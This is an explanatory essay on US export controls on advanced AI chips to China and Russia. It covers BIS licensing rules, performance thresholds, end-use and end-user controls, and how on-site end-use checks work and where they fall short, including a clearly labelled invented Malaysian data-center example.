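# End-Use Checks and the Control of Advanced Chip Exports to China and Russia

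## What the chip controls are and who enforces them

The United States restricts exports of advanced computing chips, and of many other goods with both civilian and military uses, to China and Russia under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the US Commerce Department, writes these regulations, decides who gets a license and investigates violations. Because a chip can change hands after it leaves the country, BIS also sends officers abroad on end-use checks, to find out who has the goods and how they are using them. What an officer should look for depends on the rules, which have changed many times since 2022.

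### Dual-use goods and licenses

BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the EAR, defines a "dual-use" item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. A data-center chip fits this definition because the same processor can rank products for an online shop or help to design a missile. The EAR also cover purely civilian goods, and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the government's separate arms regulations.

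Most exports need no license. An exporter needs one if the item is on the Commerce Control List and its destination requires a license for that item. Each entry on the list has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number, and a chart shows which destinations require a license for it. Even an unlisted item can need a license because of who is buying it or how it will be used, and virtually everything sent to embargoed destinations such as Cuba needs one. The EAR also forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur, which is why so many enforcement cases depend on what a seller knew.

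BIS publishes a license review policy for each kind of item and destination. Under a presumption of approval, BIS normally grants the license. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant overcomes the presumption. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its own facts. Much of the history of the chip controls consists of BIS moving particular chips and countries from one of these policies to another. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each, against a statutory benchmark of 90.

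BIS has two main halves. Export Administration runs the licensing side, and Export Enforcement, with its own investigators and analysts, handles violations.

The agency's main tool against particular buyers is the Entity List, a public list of foreign parties to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. A listing has been a much harder barrier in some years than in others. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the list over four years, or about 44 a month. Most were for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16, or fewer than two a month. BIS drew the comparison to praise the current administration, and a fall in applications could explain part of the difference, but the gap is too wide to result only from how the licenses were counted.

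The list's reach is also unsettled. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Less than two months later, during trade negotiations with China, it suspended the rule until November 10, 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

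### Which chips the rules cover

BIS draws the line between controlled and uncontrolled chips mostly by speed. Entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List covers chips above certain levels of "total processing performance" (TPP). The formula, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints it, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

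MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Chips that run AI models spend most of their time on this calculation. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. An exporter adds up the results for all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip scores differently at different bit lengths, uses the highest score. Speeds that depend on skipping the zeros in sparse data do not count.

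TPP is datasheet speed times bit length, and a score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the strictest category, 3A090.a. BIS gives two ways to reach exactly 4,800: 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits (600 × 8) or 300 trillion at 16 bits (300 × 16). Because speed is multiplied by bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score at both lengths, and a seller cannot get under the threshold by choosing which speed to quote.

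Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip central to the 2026 changes, scores above the 4,800 threshold but below 21,000, the top of the range that BIS will now consider for sale to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Dividing both limits by 16 shows that the H200 must run between 300 and 1,312.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. A chip that runs at 1,000 trillion, for example, scores 16,000, more than three times the threshold.

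A limit on speed alone would encourage designers to make smaller chips and sell more of them, so BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters (counting only the parts made with more advanced, non-planar transistors). A chip with a TPP of just 1,600 falls into the strictest category if its density is 5.92 or more, meaning an area of about 270 square millimeters or less. A chip with a TPP of 4,700, just under the main limit, would need an area of more than 793 square millimeters to stay out of that category, and would still fall into a second one, 3A090.b, which covers chips with mid-range scores. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. Separate entries cover computers that contain controlled chips, and the fast memory beside the processor has its own limit.

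### How the rules reach goods made abroad

Many of the goods that the United States wants to keep from China and Russia are made in Asia and Europe, but some are still subject to the EAR. Items that have left the United States generally remain under the EAR wherever they go next, so shipping them from one foreign country to another (a re-export) can also require a license. Foreign products with American components are subject to the EAR if their controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, normally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a small group of countries under tighter restrictions.

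Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, moved the assembly and testing of partly US-made machines to South Korea and treated the finished machines as foreign products. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS believed the machines counted as American throughout, and that the company's compliance staff had applied a test from import law that is not in the EAR.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover an item with no American parts. The BIS text in force in April 2026 sets two conditions. The first is that the item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself a direct product of such technology. The second concerns the item's destination or recipient, and generally depends on what the seller knows. An item that meets both conditions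 is subject to the EAR, and the exporter must then determine separately whether it needs a license.

One essential machine that is a direct product of US technology is enough to bring a factory's goods under US export controls, whoever owns the factory. Two German subsidiaries of Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, produced sensors and automotive software using chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers that counted as direct products of US technology. Because Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users, the goods needed an American license, which Bosch had not obtained. In June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million and blamed the lapse partly on a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020 (Miller & Chevalier).

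BIS has written several versions of this rule, each with its own product list and targets. The version for advanced chips applies to any destination.

### The two tightenings of 2022

On February 24, 2022, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, BIS announced two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The first, as in force in April 2026, covers foreign-made goods bound for Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea if they come from listed US technology or software and appear anywhere on the Commerce Control List or on two supplementary lists drawn up for Russia and Belarus. The second applies to Russian and Belarusian military users and the procurement networks that supply them, which BIS marks with a special footnote on the Entity List. It can cover products for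 these buyers that are not on any list.

The controls on China came in October of the same year and covered a much narrower range of goods. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS argued that the Chinese government had put vast resources into modernizing its military, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of using civilian technology for military ends. The first part of the rule put advanced chips, and computers containing them, on the Commerce Control List, and required a license for certain items meant for a supercomputer in China. The second part targeted China's ability to make such chips itself. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists its main provisions as new controls on chipmaking equipment, a license requirement for goods going to Chinese factories that make certain chips, and limits on what Americans may do to help those factories.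 BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for Chinese-owned factories and reviewed applications for factories owned by multinationals case by case. A companion rule tied the Entity List to foreign governments' willingness to allow end-use checks.

BIS issued the October rule before asking for comments. It received 43 responsive comments on 78 topics and answered them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter thought that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule and that smaller firms would respond by refusing legal sales. Another relayed the worry that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Several wanted more time. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. That is a fair argument about equipment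 and parts that a buyer can store for years, but it doesn't address the complaint about complexity. BIS more or less conceded that complaint by rewriting the chip entry in simpler terms.

The October 2023 revision, in force from November 17 of that year, also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to three country groups, because BIS had noticed that chips could reach China through other countries. The groups are countries that raise national security concerns (D:1), countries that raise missile proliferation concerns (D:4) and countries under a US arms embargo (D:5). The extension left out countries that are also in either of two groups of closer partners. China, Russia and Belarus are all in D:5. BIS set a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries. For the rest it set a presumption of approval, unless the customer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company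 in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company could no longer improve its chances by taking delivery at a foreign branch.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to November 2026

After the 2023 revision the rules moved in both directions, sometimes within months.

- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into three tiers for the purpose of chip licensing, with China in the lowest. On May 13, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. A second rule from the same week, on the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, stayed in effect.
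- April 2025: The Trump administration restricted exports of certain companies' AI chips. BIS counts the restriction on Nvidia's H20, which the previous administration had let companies sell to China without a license, among its achievements for the year.
- September 2025: BIS revoked the standing permission under which foreign-owned chip factories in China could import American equipment without individual licenses, with effect from the end of the year.
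- January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and its equivalents, along with less advanced chips, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). President Trump had announced in December that he would allow such sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, JD Supra notes.
- November 2026: A rule in force from November 19 put restrictions on data centers abroad that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

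The chip controls can change quickly. The H20 was weak enough to fall outside the licensing rules until 2025, when BIS restricted it. Nine months later, BIS adopted a policy under which a Chinese buyer could apply for the stronger H200 and expect the application to be considered.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and cites Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, as the reason. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are AI chips, not a more powerful class of chip.

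The United States now controls chip exports to Russia more strictly than those to China. The Russian controls cover almost everything on the Commerce Control List, and advanced chips still face the presumption of denial that BIS set for all D:5 countries in 2023. A January 2026 change relaxed it for China and Macau only. The change covers chips shipped from the United States after testing in an American laboratory and under other conditions, but re-exports of the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 found in Russia has therefore almost certainly arrived illegally, while one found in China may have a valid license, so the officer who finds it there has to establish who is using it and for what.

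## End use, end user and the case for checking both

### Four ways to control one chip

The EAR can restrict an export based on the item, its destination, who will use it (the end user) or what they will use it for (the end use). A seller of an Nvidia H200 to a buyer in Frankfurt would reach different conclusions about whether the sale is restricted depending on which of these it checks.

The H200 falls into category 3A090.a regardless of destination, but the destination determines whether the sale needs a license. A seller can ship it to Frankfurt without one because Germany is among the closer partners that BIS left out of the 2023 extension. Shipments to Kuala Lumpur have needed a license since November 2026, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS may review applications for Shanghai case by case, and it presumes denial for Moscow.

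Now suppose the Frankfurt buyer is the German branch of a Chinese company. The sale then needs a license, because since November 2023 BIS has required one for customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they take delivery. This end-user control survived BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) both stress. The Entity List is also an end-user control, though BIS still does not apply it automatically to companies that listed parties own. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the list to those companies.

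Finally, suppose the buyer is a German company that rents out the chips in its data center. Neither the destination nor the buyer triggers a license requirement, but the seller needs a license if it knows that the data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each. Whether one H200 needs a license can therefore depend on how much of the data center's other computing power goes to Chinese customers.

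Part 744 of the regulations contains the end-use and end-user controls. Its rule on military buyers treats China and Russia differently. According to BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, an exporter to China needs a license for items on a special list if it knows they are intended "entirely or in part" for a military end use or a military end user. For Russia and Belarus, the same requirement covers any item subject to the EAR. BIS reviews license applications for China under a presumption of denial and those for Russia under a policy of denial, with an exception for basic food and medicine.

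The definitions in this rule are broad. Military end use includes building an item into a weapon and any use that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair, development or production of one. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and anyone, including a private company, whose activities are intended to support military end uses. When goods need a license for some other reason, as the H200 does for China, the presumption of denial still applies if they are meant for the Chinese military. Civilian and military buyers in China can therefore face different standards of review for the same chip.

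### What a seller "knows"

Most of these end-use rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which the EAR define more broadly than its ordinary meaning. It includes being aware that something is highly probable, not just being certain of it. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided learning them. A seller who sees strong signs that a trading firm is buying for a weapons laboratory and decides not to ask can therefore have "knowledge" in the legal sense.

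This wording dates from 1996, according to NYU Law's compliance blog. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase "high probability" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the current definition keeps the older text. BIS now relies on that text more heavily. NYU Law's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a 2025 settlement based on awareness of a high probability rather than on actual knowledge, and calls this an escalation.

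A "red flag" is an abnormal circumstance suggesting that goods may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. The "Know Your Customer" guidance from BIS lists more than two dozen. Some are mismatches between the product and the buyer or destination, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or equipment set up for 120 volts going to a country that uses 220. Others include a customer who declines routine installation, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a buyer who does not know what the product does but still wants it.

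Without a red flag, a seller may take the customer's word and need not verify it. Once a red flag appears, the seller must inquire and judge whether the answers explain it. If they don't and the seller ships anyway, BIS may treat the seller as having known. The seller can instead drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application. The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", such as telling the sales force to discourage customers from discussing end use. BIS can attribute what one employee knows to the whole firm, including a warning that a salesperson received but never passed on.

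In May 2025, BIS added red flags for AI chips in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. They include a customer who received no such chips before the controls began in October 2022, a bulk order to a residential address, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run what it is buying.

The November 2026 rule on data centers goes further. A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge is expected to hold records of how the data center checks its own customers, even if nothing looks suspicious. Lawyers describe the consequences differently when a data center doesn't provide enough information. The National Law Review (2026) treats this as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that suppliers "are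 presumed to know of a prohibited end use".

### From dual use to inspection

These rules govern what sellers must do with the information they receive. The case for sending an official abroad to check rests on four premises: the same chip serves civilian and military work, the harm it does depends on who uses it and how, the paperwork comes from people who want the sale to go through, and goods can be moved or put to a different use after delivery. If all four hold, someone with no stake in the sale has to check in person.

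Hardly anyone disputes that the same chip can have both civilian and military uses. An appendix to the EAR, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Military End-Use Examples for § 744.17*, lists cruise missiles, targeting radar and reconnaissance drones among the military uses of general-purpose microprocessors. BIS said in its 2025 guidance that China uses advanced chips for military planning, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

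But a critic can accept this and conclude that it is simpler to refuse every sale to the country. A ban on all sales, which is roughly the policy on advanced chips for Russia, leaves no lawful deliveries to inspect.

A Russian buyer who is denied a license will look for a middleman in a country where the sale is lawful, and an American officer may be able to visit that middleman. BIS already advises banks to compare their customers with lists of firms that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. For China, the objection became much weaker once BIS opened a route for lawful H200 sales.

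### Whether a civilian user stays civilian

China's strategy of military-civil fusion is a much harder problem for the argument. If the state can transfer a civilian company's technology to the army whenever it likes, an officer who finds a civilian company at the address on the license learns little about the eventual harm. Civilian sales can also free up other chips for military use. If an internet company buys H200s, a weapons laboratory may get the Chinese-made chips the company no longer needs, without anyone breaking a rule.

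Defenders of checks can reply that a national strategy does not show that every company takes part in it, and that the military end-use rule already covers mixed users because partial military use is enough to trigger it. This reply is strong for companies that already work for the military but weak for those the government may call on next year, and it does not address the point about substitution.

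If fully accepted, though, the fusion objection is a reason to sell nothing rather than to sell without inspection. BIS's current policy on the H200 makes sense only if some Chinese buyers pose an acceptable risk, and a government that believes this needs a way to identify them.

### Who writes the papers, and what happens next

Much of what a seller knows about end use comes from the customer. In its 2025 guidance, BIS recommends that sellers of AI chips get a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use. Both the customer and the seller want the sale to go through, so neither gains from an answer that might prevent it.

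Sellers face penalties, so they have reason to care who their customers are. They often install and service what they sell, and may know a customer far better than a visiting official does. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance calls industry the "front line of defense". But a seller's liability depends on what it knows or can find out. A well-prepared front company, with a plausible website, a sensible order and a real data center as its address, gives the seller no warning signs to ignore, and it can read the published red flags and avoid them.

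BIS seems to accept this. Its 2025 guidance recommends, as best practice, visiting the data center or hiring an independent certified auditor to confirm what the customer has attested. This complicates the argument, because the independent person need not be a government officer. A private auditor would do just as well if the data center gave full access and the auditor had no reason to please whoever was paying, though the second condition is doubtful.

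The last premise concerns what happens after delivery, when chips can be moved or legally transferred without moving. The 2025 guidance defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user, so a data center can make one by giving a new customer access to chips that stay in the same rack. Morrison Foerster notes that under the November 2026 rule, this applies even to a holder who took no part in the original sale.

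Inspection is weakest at establishing how chips are used. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), officers visit to verify that goods "are accounted for and being used as intended". An officer can account for chips by counting them and checking their serial numbers against the invoice, but cannot see what they have computed. A machine tool often leaves traces of its work on the factory floor, but a processor's past work survives mainly in logs, so verifying its use depends largely on records that the person under inspection controls.

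Counting the chips is still useful, because a smuggler who resells them has to take them out of the rack, and an empty rack is hard to explain. Contracts and customer accounts can also contradict a false story, especially if the officer asks for them with little warning. But a buyer who misuses the chips on site and keeps tidy records can pass the same visit.

### A university cluster and a commercial cloud

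Suppose a Chinese university wants 64 H200s for a shared computing cluster that will serve biologists, physicists and a laboratory that designs radar for the air force. Radar design counts as developing a military item, and the rule sets no minimum share of military use. If the application mentions the laboratory, BIS presumes denial, even though the university is not part of the armed forces and most of the work is civilian.

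If the application leaves the laboratory out, the seller may never find out. BIS has dealt with a similar problem in chip factories. When a bridge or tunnel connects a building that makes older chips to one that makes advanced chips, BIS treats them as a single facility unless it has issued an opinion clearing the older-chip building. None of the published red flags sets a similar rule for departments that share a cluster. An officer who visited after delivery would find all 64 chips in place. Visiting before shipment and asking who would have accounts would be more likely to reveal the radar laboratory.

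With a cloud company, it's hard to say who the end user is. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A cloud company in Shanghai receives the chips, but its customers use them from their own offices. For years BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The January 2026 policy addressed this through licensing, requiring the exporter to confirm that no barred party will get access, "even remotely or after the sale", and the buyer to screen its own customers, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

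Suppose that a military institute rents computing time from this company through a small software firm. Counting the chips would be nearly useless, because every chip is where it should be and the account is in the software firm's name. To find the institute, the officer would need the customer list, the ownership of the firms on it, and some reason to pick out that firm.

If the cloud company is in Frankfurt instead, different rules apply, but the end use is just as hard to check. A rental of 50 chips is far below the threshold in the November rule. A supplier may still need a license for any number of chips if it knows that the data center will train a model for a Chinese party and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But the data center itself may not know what the model is for.

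A buyer's certificate can't prove who has a chip, but an independent visitor can often find out. Checking what the chip has been used for is harder, though a visitor with access to customer records will catch some lies. Reasoning about dual use can't establish how often officers get that access, how many lies they catch, or whether buyers expect a visit. Officers verify less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year, so buyers may have little reason to expect one.

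## What an end-use check involves

According to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, an end-use check is an on-site visit to a party in an export transaction to find out whether that party is a reliable recipient of American goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which deals with checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection (the visit itself), documentation and reporting.

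Export compliance specialists in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis choose the targets, collect the documents and record the results. Export control officers, whom BIS stations abroad, make most of the visits.

### Before or after shipment

BIS makes a pre-license check while it is still considering an application. An officer visits the proposed buyer to confirm that the company is what it claims to be and is suited to receive the goods. According to a 2004 BIS description of the process, the bureau's enforcement staff then factor the result into their recommendation to the licensing offices. In a post-shipment verification, an officer confirms after delivery that the goods reached the authorized party and that the party is using them as the license allows.

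A pre-license check can stop a bad sale, but there are no goods to count yet, so a dishonest buyer only has to show the officer a tidy office and a believable plan. On a later visit, the officer can compare the plan with what is in the building, but the goods may already be gone.

Specialists choose pre-license checks from pending license applications, so an AI server that can go to Frankfurt without a license can be checked only after it ships. BIS does verify unlicensed shipments. Scot Gonzales's *Regional End Use Monitoring*, a presentation by BIS's export control officer in Frankfurt, describes a verification of electronic components that an American company had sold to a British one without needing a license. The British company had put false information on its end-user statement, and the American seller believed that the end user was in Britain.

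### Choosing whom to visit

Each year BIS issues a targeting strategy that sets out which goods and regions specialists should prioritize. The specialists then search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations, and submit their choices for approval. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also request checks.

Before anyone travels, the specialist asks the exporter or freight forwarder for documents:

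- the license, with all its conditions
- the export filing
- the air waybill or bill of lading
- the purchase order or invoice
- a technical description of the goods, with pictures if possible

If these papers resolve the specialist's doubts, BIS generally does not conduct a post-shipment verification. BIS obtains and evaluates records for more than 2,000 shipments a year, according to Gonzales. Gonzales tells companies that the request is routine and does not necessarily mean BIS suspects the buyer. But an exporter may well mention the request to its customer, so a careful smuggler could learn of BIS's interest before an officer makes contact.

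How well checks are targeted depends heavily on who chooses them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) reports that auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists then choosing checks and found that they used different methods. Some looked at shipments from the previous month, while others went back as far as three years. Auditors found much the same in their 2026 work on Russia.

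Some of this variation makes sense. A specialist who covers the Gulf will look for different patterns from one who covers Western Europe, and years of experience can be more useful than a checklist. But specialists did not write their methods down, so a method could be lost when the specialist who used it left.

They also did most of the searching by hand, across several unconnected databases. A senior BIS official compared it to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS records its checks in a case-management system that it originally designed to track investigations. The software can't combine data from different sources or suggest targets.

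Poor records also keep BIS from reliably learning which kinds of suspicion lead to bad ratings and which waste officers' time. In the 2020 audit, auditors examined five targeting criteria that they could test against the data and found that specialists had recorded the matching reason for opening a check no more than 66 percent of the time.

### Arranging and making the visit

The specialist notifies the foreign company, its government or both, and the officer arranges a date with them and the US embassy, so the company usually knows about the check in advance.

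The EAR require foreign recipients of controlled goods to produce their records when BIS asks for them, and Gonzales cites this provision as BIS's authority for checks. BIS can penalize a company that refuses, but the provision doesn't give American officials the right to enter a building in another country. The officer needs the company's consent and, in some places, the host government's. If BIS can't reach the company, or the government won't schedule a check within a reasonable time, BIS may put the company on its public Unverified List.

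Sometimes BIS itself fails to carry out checks it has approved. In a June 2026 audit of checks in China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 23 approved verifications, covering about $1.75 million in goods, that nobody had done. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors because the case-management system does not alert anyone when a check is overdue. The auditors recommended that supervisors make sure specialists tell officers which verifications to do.

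Officers cover the country where they are posted and some of its neighbors. For other countries, BIS sends two special agents from the United States under its Sentinel Program. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sentinel Program* (2015), these agents assess buyers named in pending applications, find out what happened to goods already shipped, brief foreign companies on the rules and meet host-government officials. Commercial officers at US embassies also make some visits, but their main job is to promote American exports, which can conflict with conducting checks that may block them.

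Sentinel trips let BIS check places where it has no permanent officer, but the agents have to fit many checks into each trip. A trip to Israel in November 2015 included at least 42. Several of these may have concerned the same company, because BIS opens checks on individual transactions. Even so, two people on a short trip have little time to return to a site where something looked wrong.

On site, the officer compares the goods with the paperwork, asks how the company uses them and reviews the license conditions. The officer may also collect photographs, emails and shipping documents. Gonzales lists common problems such as companies not knowing their own country's trade laws, failing to name the actual end user on license applications, or leaving it to freight forwarders to get permits.

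Officers also use the visit to explain American rules and to build good relations with local industry. This probably gets them access to more sites, but it may also make it harder to treat the host as a suspect.

### The rating and what follows it

The officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the result and any follow-up needed in the case-management system. According to the June audit, BIS guidance gives the specialist 10 days after receiving the results to submit a favorable check for closure, and 5 days to submit any other. A supervisor makes the final decision.

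| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The end user is complying with the license and the EAR | None |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use | Add the party to the Watch List and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company could not be found or could not account for the goods | Add the party to the Watch List and consider nominating it to the Unverified List |

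The Office of Enforcement Analysis uses BIS's internal Watch List to flag parties for closer screening when they appear in license applications. Sellers can't consult the list, and it should have little effect on a sale that needs no license, because BIS receives no application to screen. An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case.

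BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the Watch List within days of the check's closure, but for one Russia-related check the listing took 706 days.

An unverified rating can mean that a front company has vanished from its address or that an honest company's government would not let the officer visit. Until at least 2018, BIS also had a fourth rating, "limited", which the 2026 audits do not mention.

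The meaning of "favorable" has also changed. In the 2020 audit, it meant that BIS considered the party a reliable recipient of American goods, which an officer can reasonably judge after a visit. In both 2026 audits, it means that the end user "is using the exported item in full compliance" with the license and the regulations. That definition doesn't fit a pre-license check, because the buyer doesn't have the item yet, and an officer can't observe enough at a data center to establish full compliance.

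Supervisors rely mostly on the trip report when they set the final rating. Specialists sometimes left out the photographs and shipping documents that would have let a supervisor verify the report. For seven of the Russia-related checks, specialists couldn't find any supporting documents, including the report itself.

Late paperwork can also prevent BIS from bringing a case. Sentinel teams must report within 30 days of returning, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported in 2020 that they met that deadline for only 10 of their 39 trips in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. For two trips, specialists entered the results 463 days after the agents returned. When the auditors collected their data in April 2018, two checks from fiscal year 2012 were still open, on goods shipped in 2010 and 2011. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so by then it had probably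 lost the chance to act on either.

### An invented example: 64 servers in Malaysia

The companies, people and events in this example are made up, but the rules are real. An American manufacturer wants to sell 64 AI servers, each containing eight Nvidia H200 chips, to a data-center operator in Malaysia. The operator is locally owned, so the sale needs a license under the November 2026 rule.

The order contains 512 chips at about 16,000 TPP each, or roughly 8.2 million TPP in total. Even if the operator rented all of them to a single Chinese company, the total would be below the 12 million TPP at which the new data-center control applies. About thirty more servers of the same kind would push it past that threshold, and they could be in another building, because the rule counts linked data centers together.

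A specialist in Washington notices that the operator is a year old and has never bought advanced chips, and requests a pre-license check. The export control officer in Singapore visits and finds a finished hall with enough power and cooling for the servers, a signed lease and a list of prospective customers. The rating is favorable. BIS grants the license on four conditions:

- The servers stay at the named address.
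- The operator does not resell them.
- The operator gives no access to customers with headquarters in China or any other D:5 country.
- The operator keeps customer records and allows US officials to inspect the site.

Seven months after delivery, BIS selects the shipment for a post-shipment verification. The specialist obtains the license, the export filing, the air waybill, the invoice and a packing list with the serial numbers of all 64 servers and 512 chips. The operator agrees to a visit ten days later.

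The officer walks along the racks with the packing list and matches 61 servers. Three are missing, and the manager says they went back to the manufacturer for repair. If the manager produces a repair order with the right serial numbers and the manufacturer confirms it, the check can still be favorable. If there is no paperwork and the manufacturer knows nothing about a repair, the officer can't establish where the servers are and the check is unverified. The specialist then puts the operator on the Watch List and considers nominating it to the Unverified List. If the three servers turn up at a trading company in Hong Kong, the rating is unfavorable and the specialist also opens an investigative lead.

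The 61 matches don't show that the chips are still in the servers, because the label on the outside identifies only the server, and a thief can remove and sell the boards inside that hold the chips. To read a chip's own serial number, the officer has to open the server or ask the operator to retrieve the number by software. In the second case, the number comes from a computer that the operator controls.

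Opening servers is slow and interrupts paying customers, so an officer will probably open only a few. Suppose that all 64 servers are in the racks but the operator has emptied 8 of them. If the officer opens 5 at random, the chance of finding at least one empty server is:

1 − (56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60) ≈ 50 percent

Opening 10 servers raises the chance to about 76 percent. These figures assume that the officer chooses which servers to open. If the manager suggests which ones to open, the chance could be close to zero.

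### What the officer can't see

Suppose the officer in Malaysia finds all 64 servers and accounts for all 512 chips. The officer can then report that on that day the machines were at this address, their serial numbers matched the packing list, and they were switched on and seemed to be doing what the operator said. This evidence is useful because it rules out the simplest kind of diversion, in which the goods go straight from the airport to another country.

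The officer learns little from the visit about compliance with the third license condition, which bars access for Chinese customers. As with the Shanghai cloud company, counting the chips doesn't show who rents them, especially if the customer goes through a local intermediary. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the November rule covers access through intermediaries, so the arrangement could be illegal even if the officer finds no trace of it. How the chips were used in the seven months before the visit is just as hard to determine, unless the operator kept accurate logs.

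The serial-number match also shows only that the servers were there when the officer visited. The operator could move them the following weekend, and BIS would probably learn of it only through a second check, a tip, or a service engineer who found the racks empty. The November rule requires a supplier that ships without a license to warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use needs BIS authorization. That warning helps only with operators that intend to comply, since a dishonest one already knows it is breaking the rules.

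BIS could address some of this by visiting more often or with less notice, which would be particularly useful for goods as portable as chips. But more visits to one site mean fewer to others, and shorter notice depends on the host's cooperation.

### Checks on weapons

The United States has two separate programs for checking weapons, which Gonzales's presentation covers alongside BIS's. The State Department runs Blue Lantern, which covers arms that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers, along with related technology, services and brokering. The Defense Department runs Golden Sentry, which covers arms that the US government sells to other governments.

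In both Blue Lantern and BIS's program, a private company makes the sale, the government licenses it, and American officials may visit the buyer before or after delivery.

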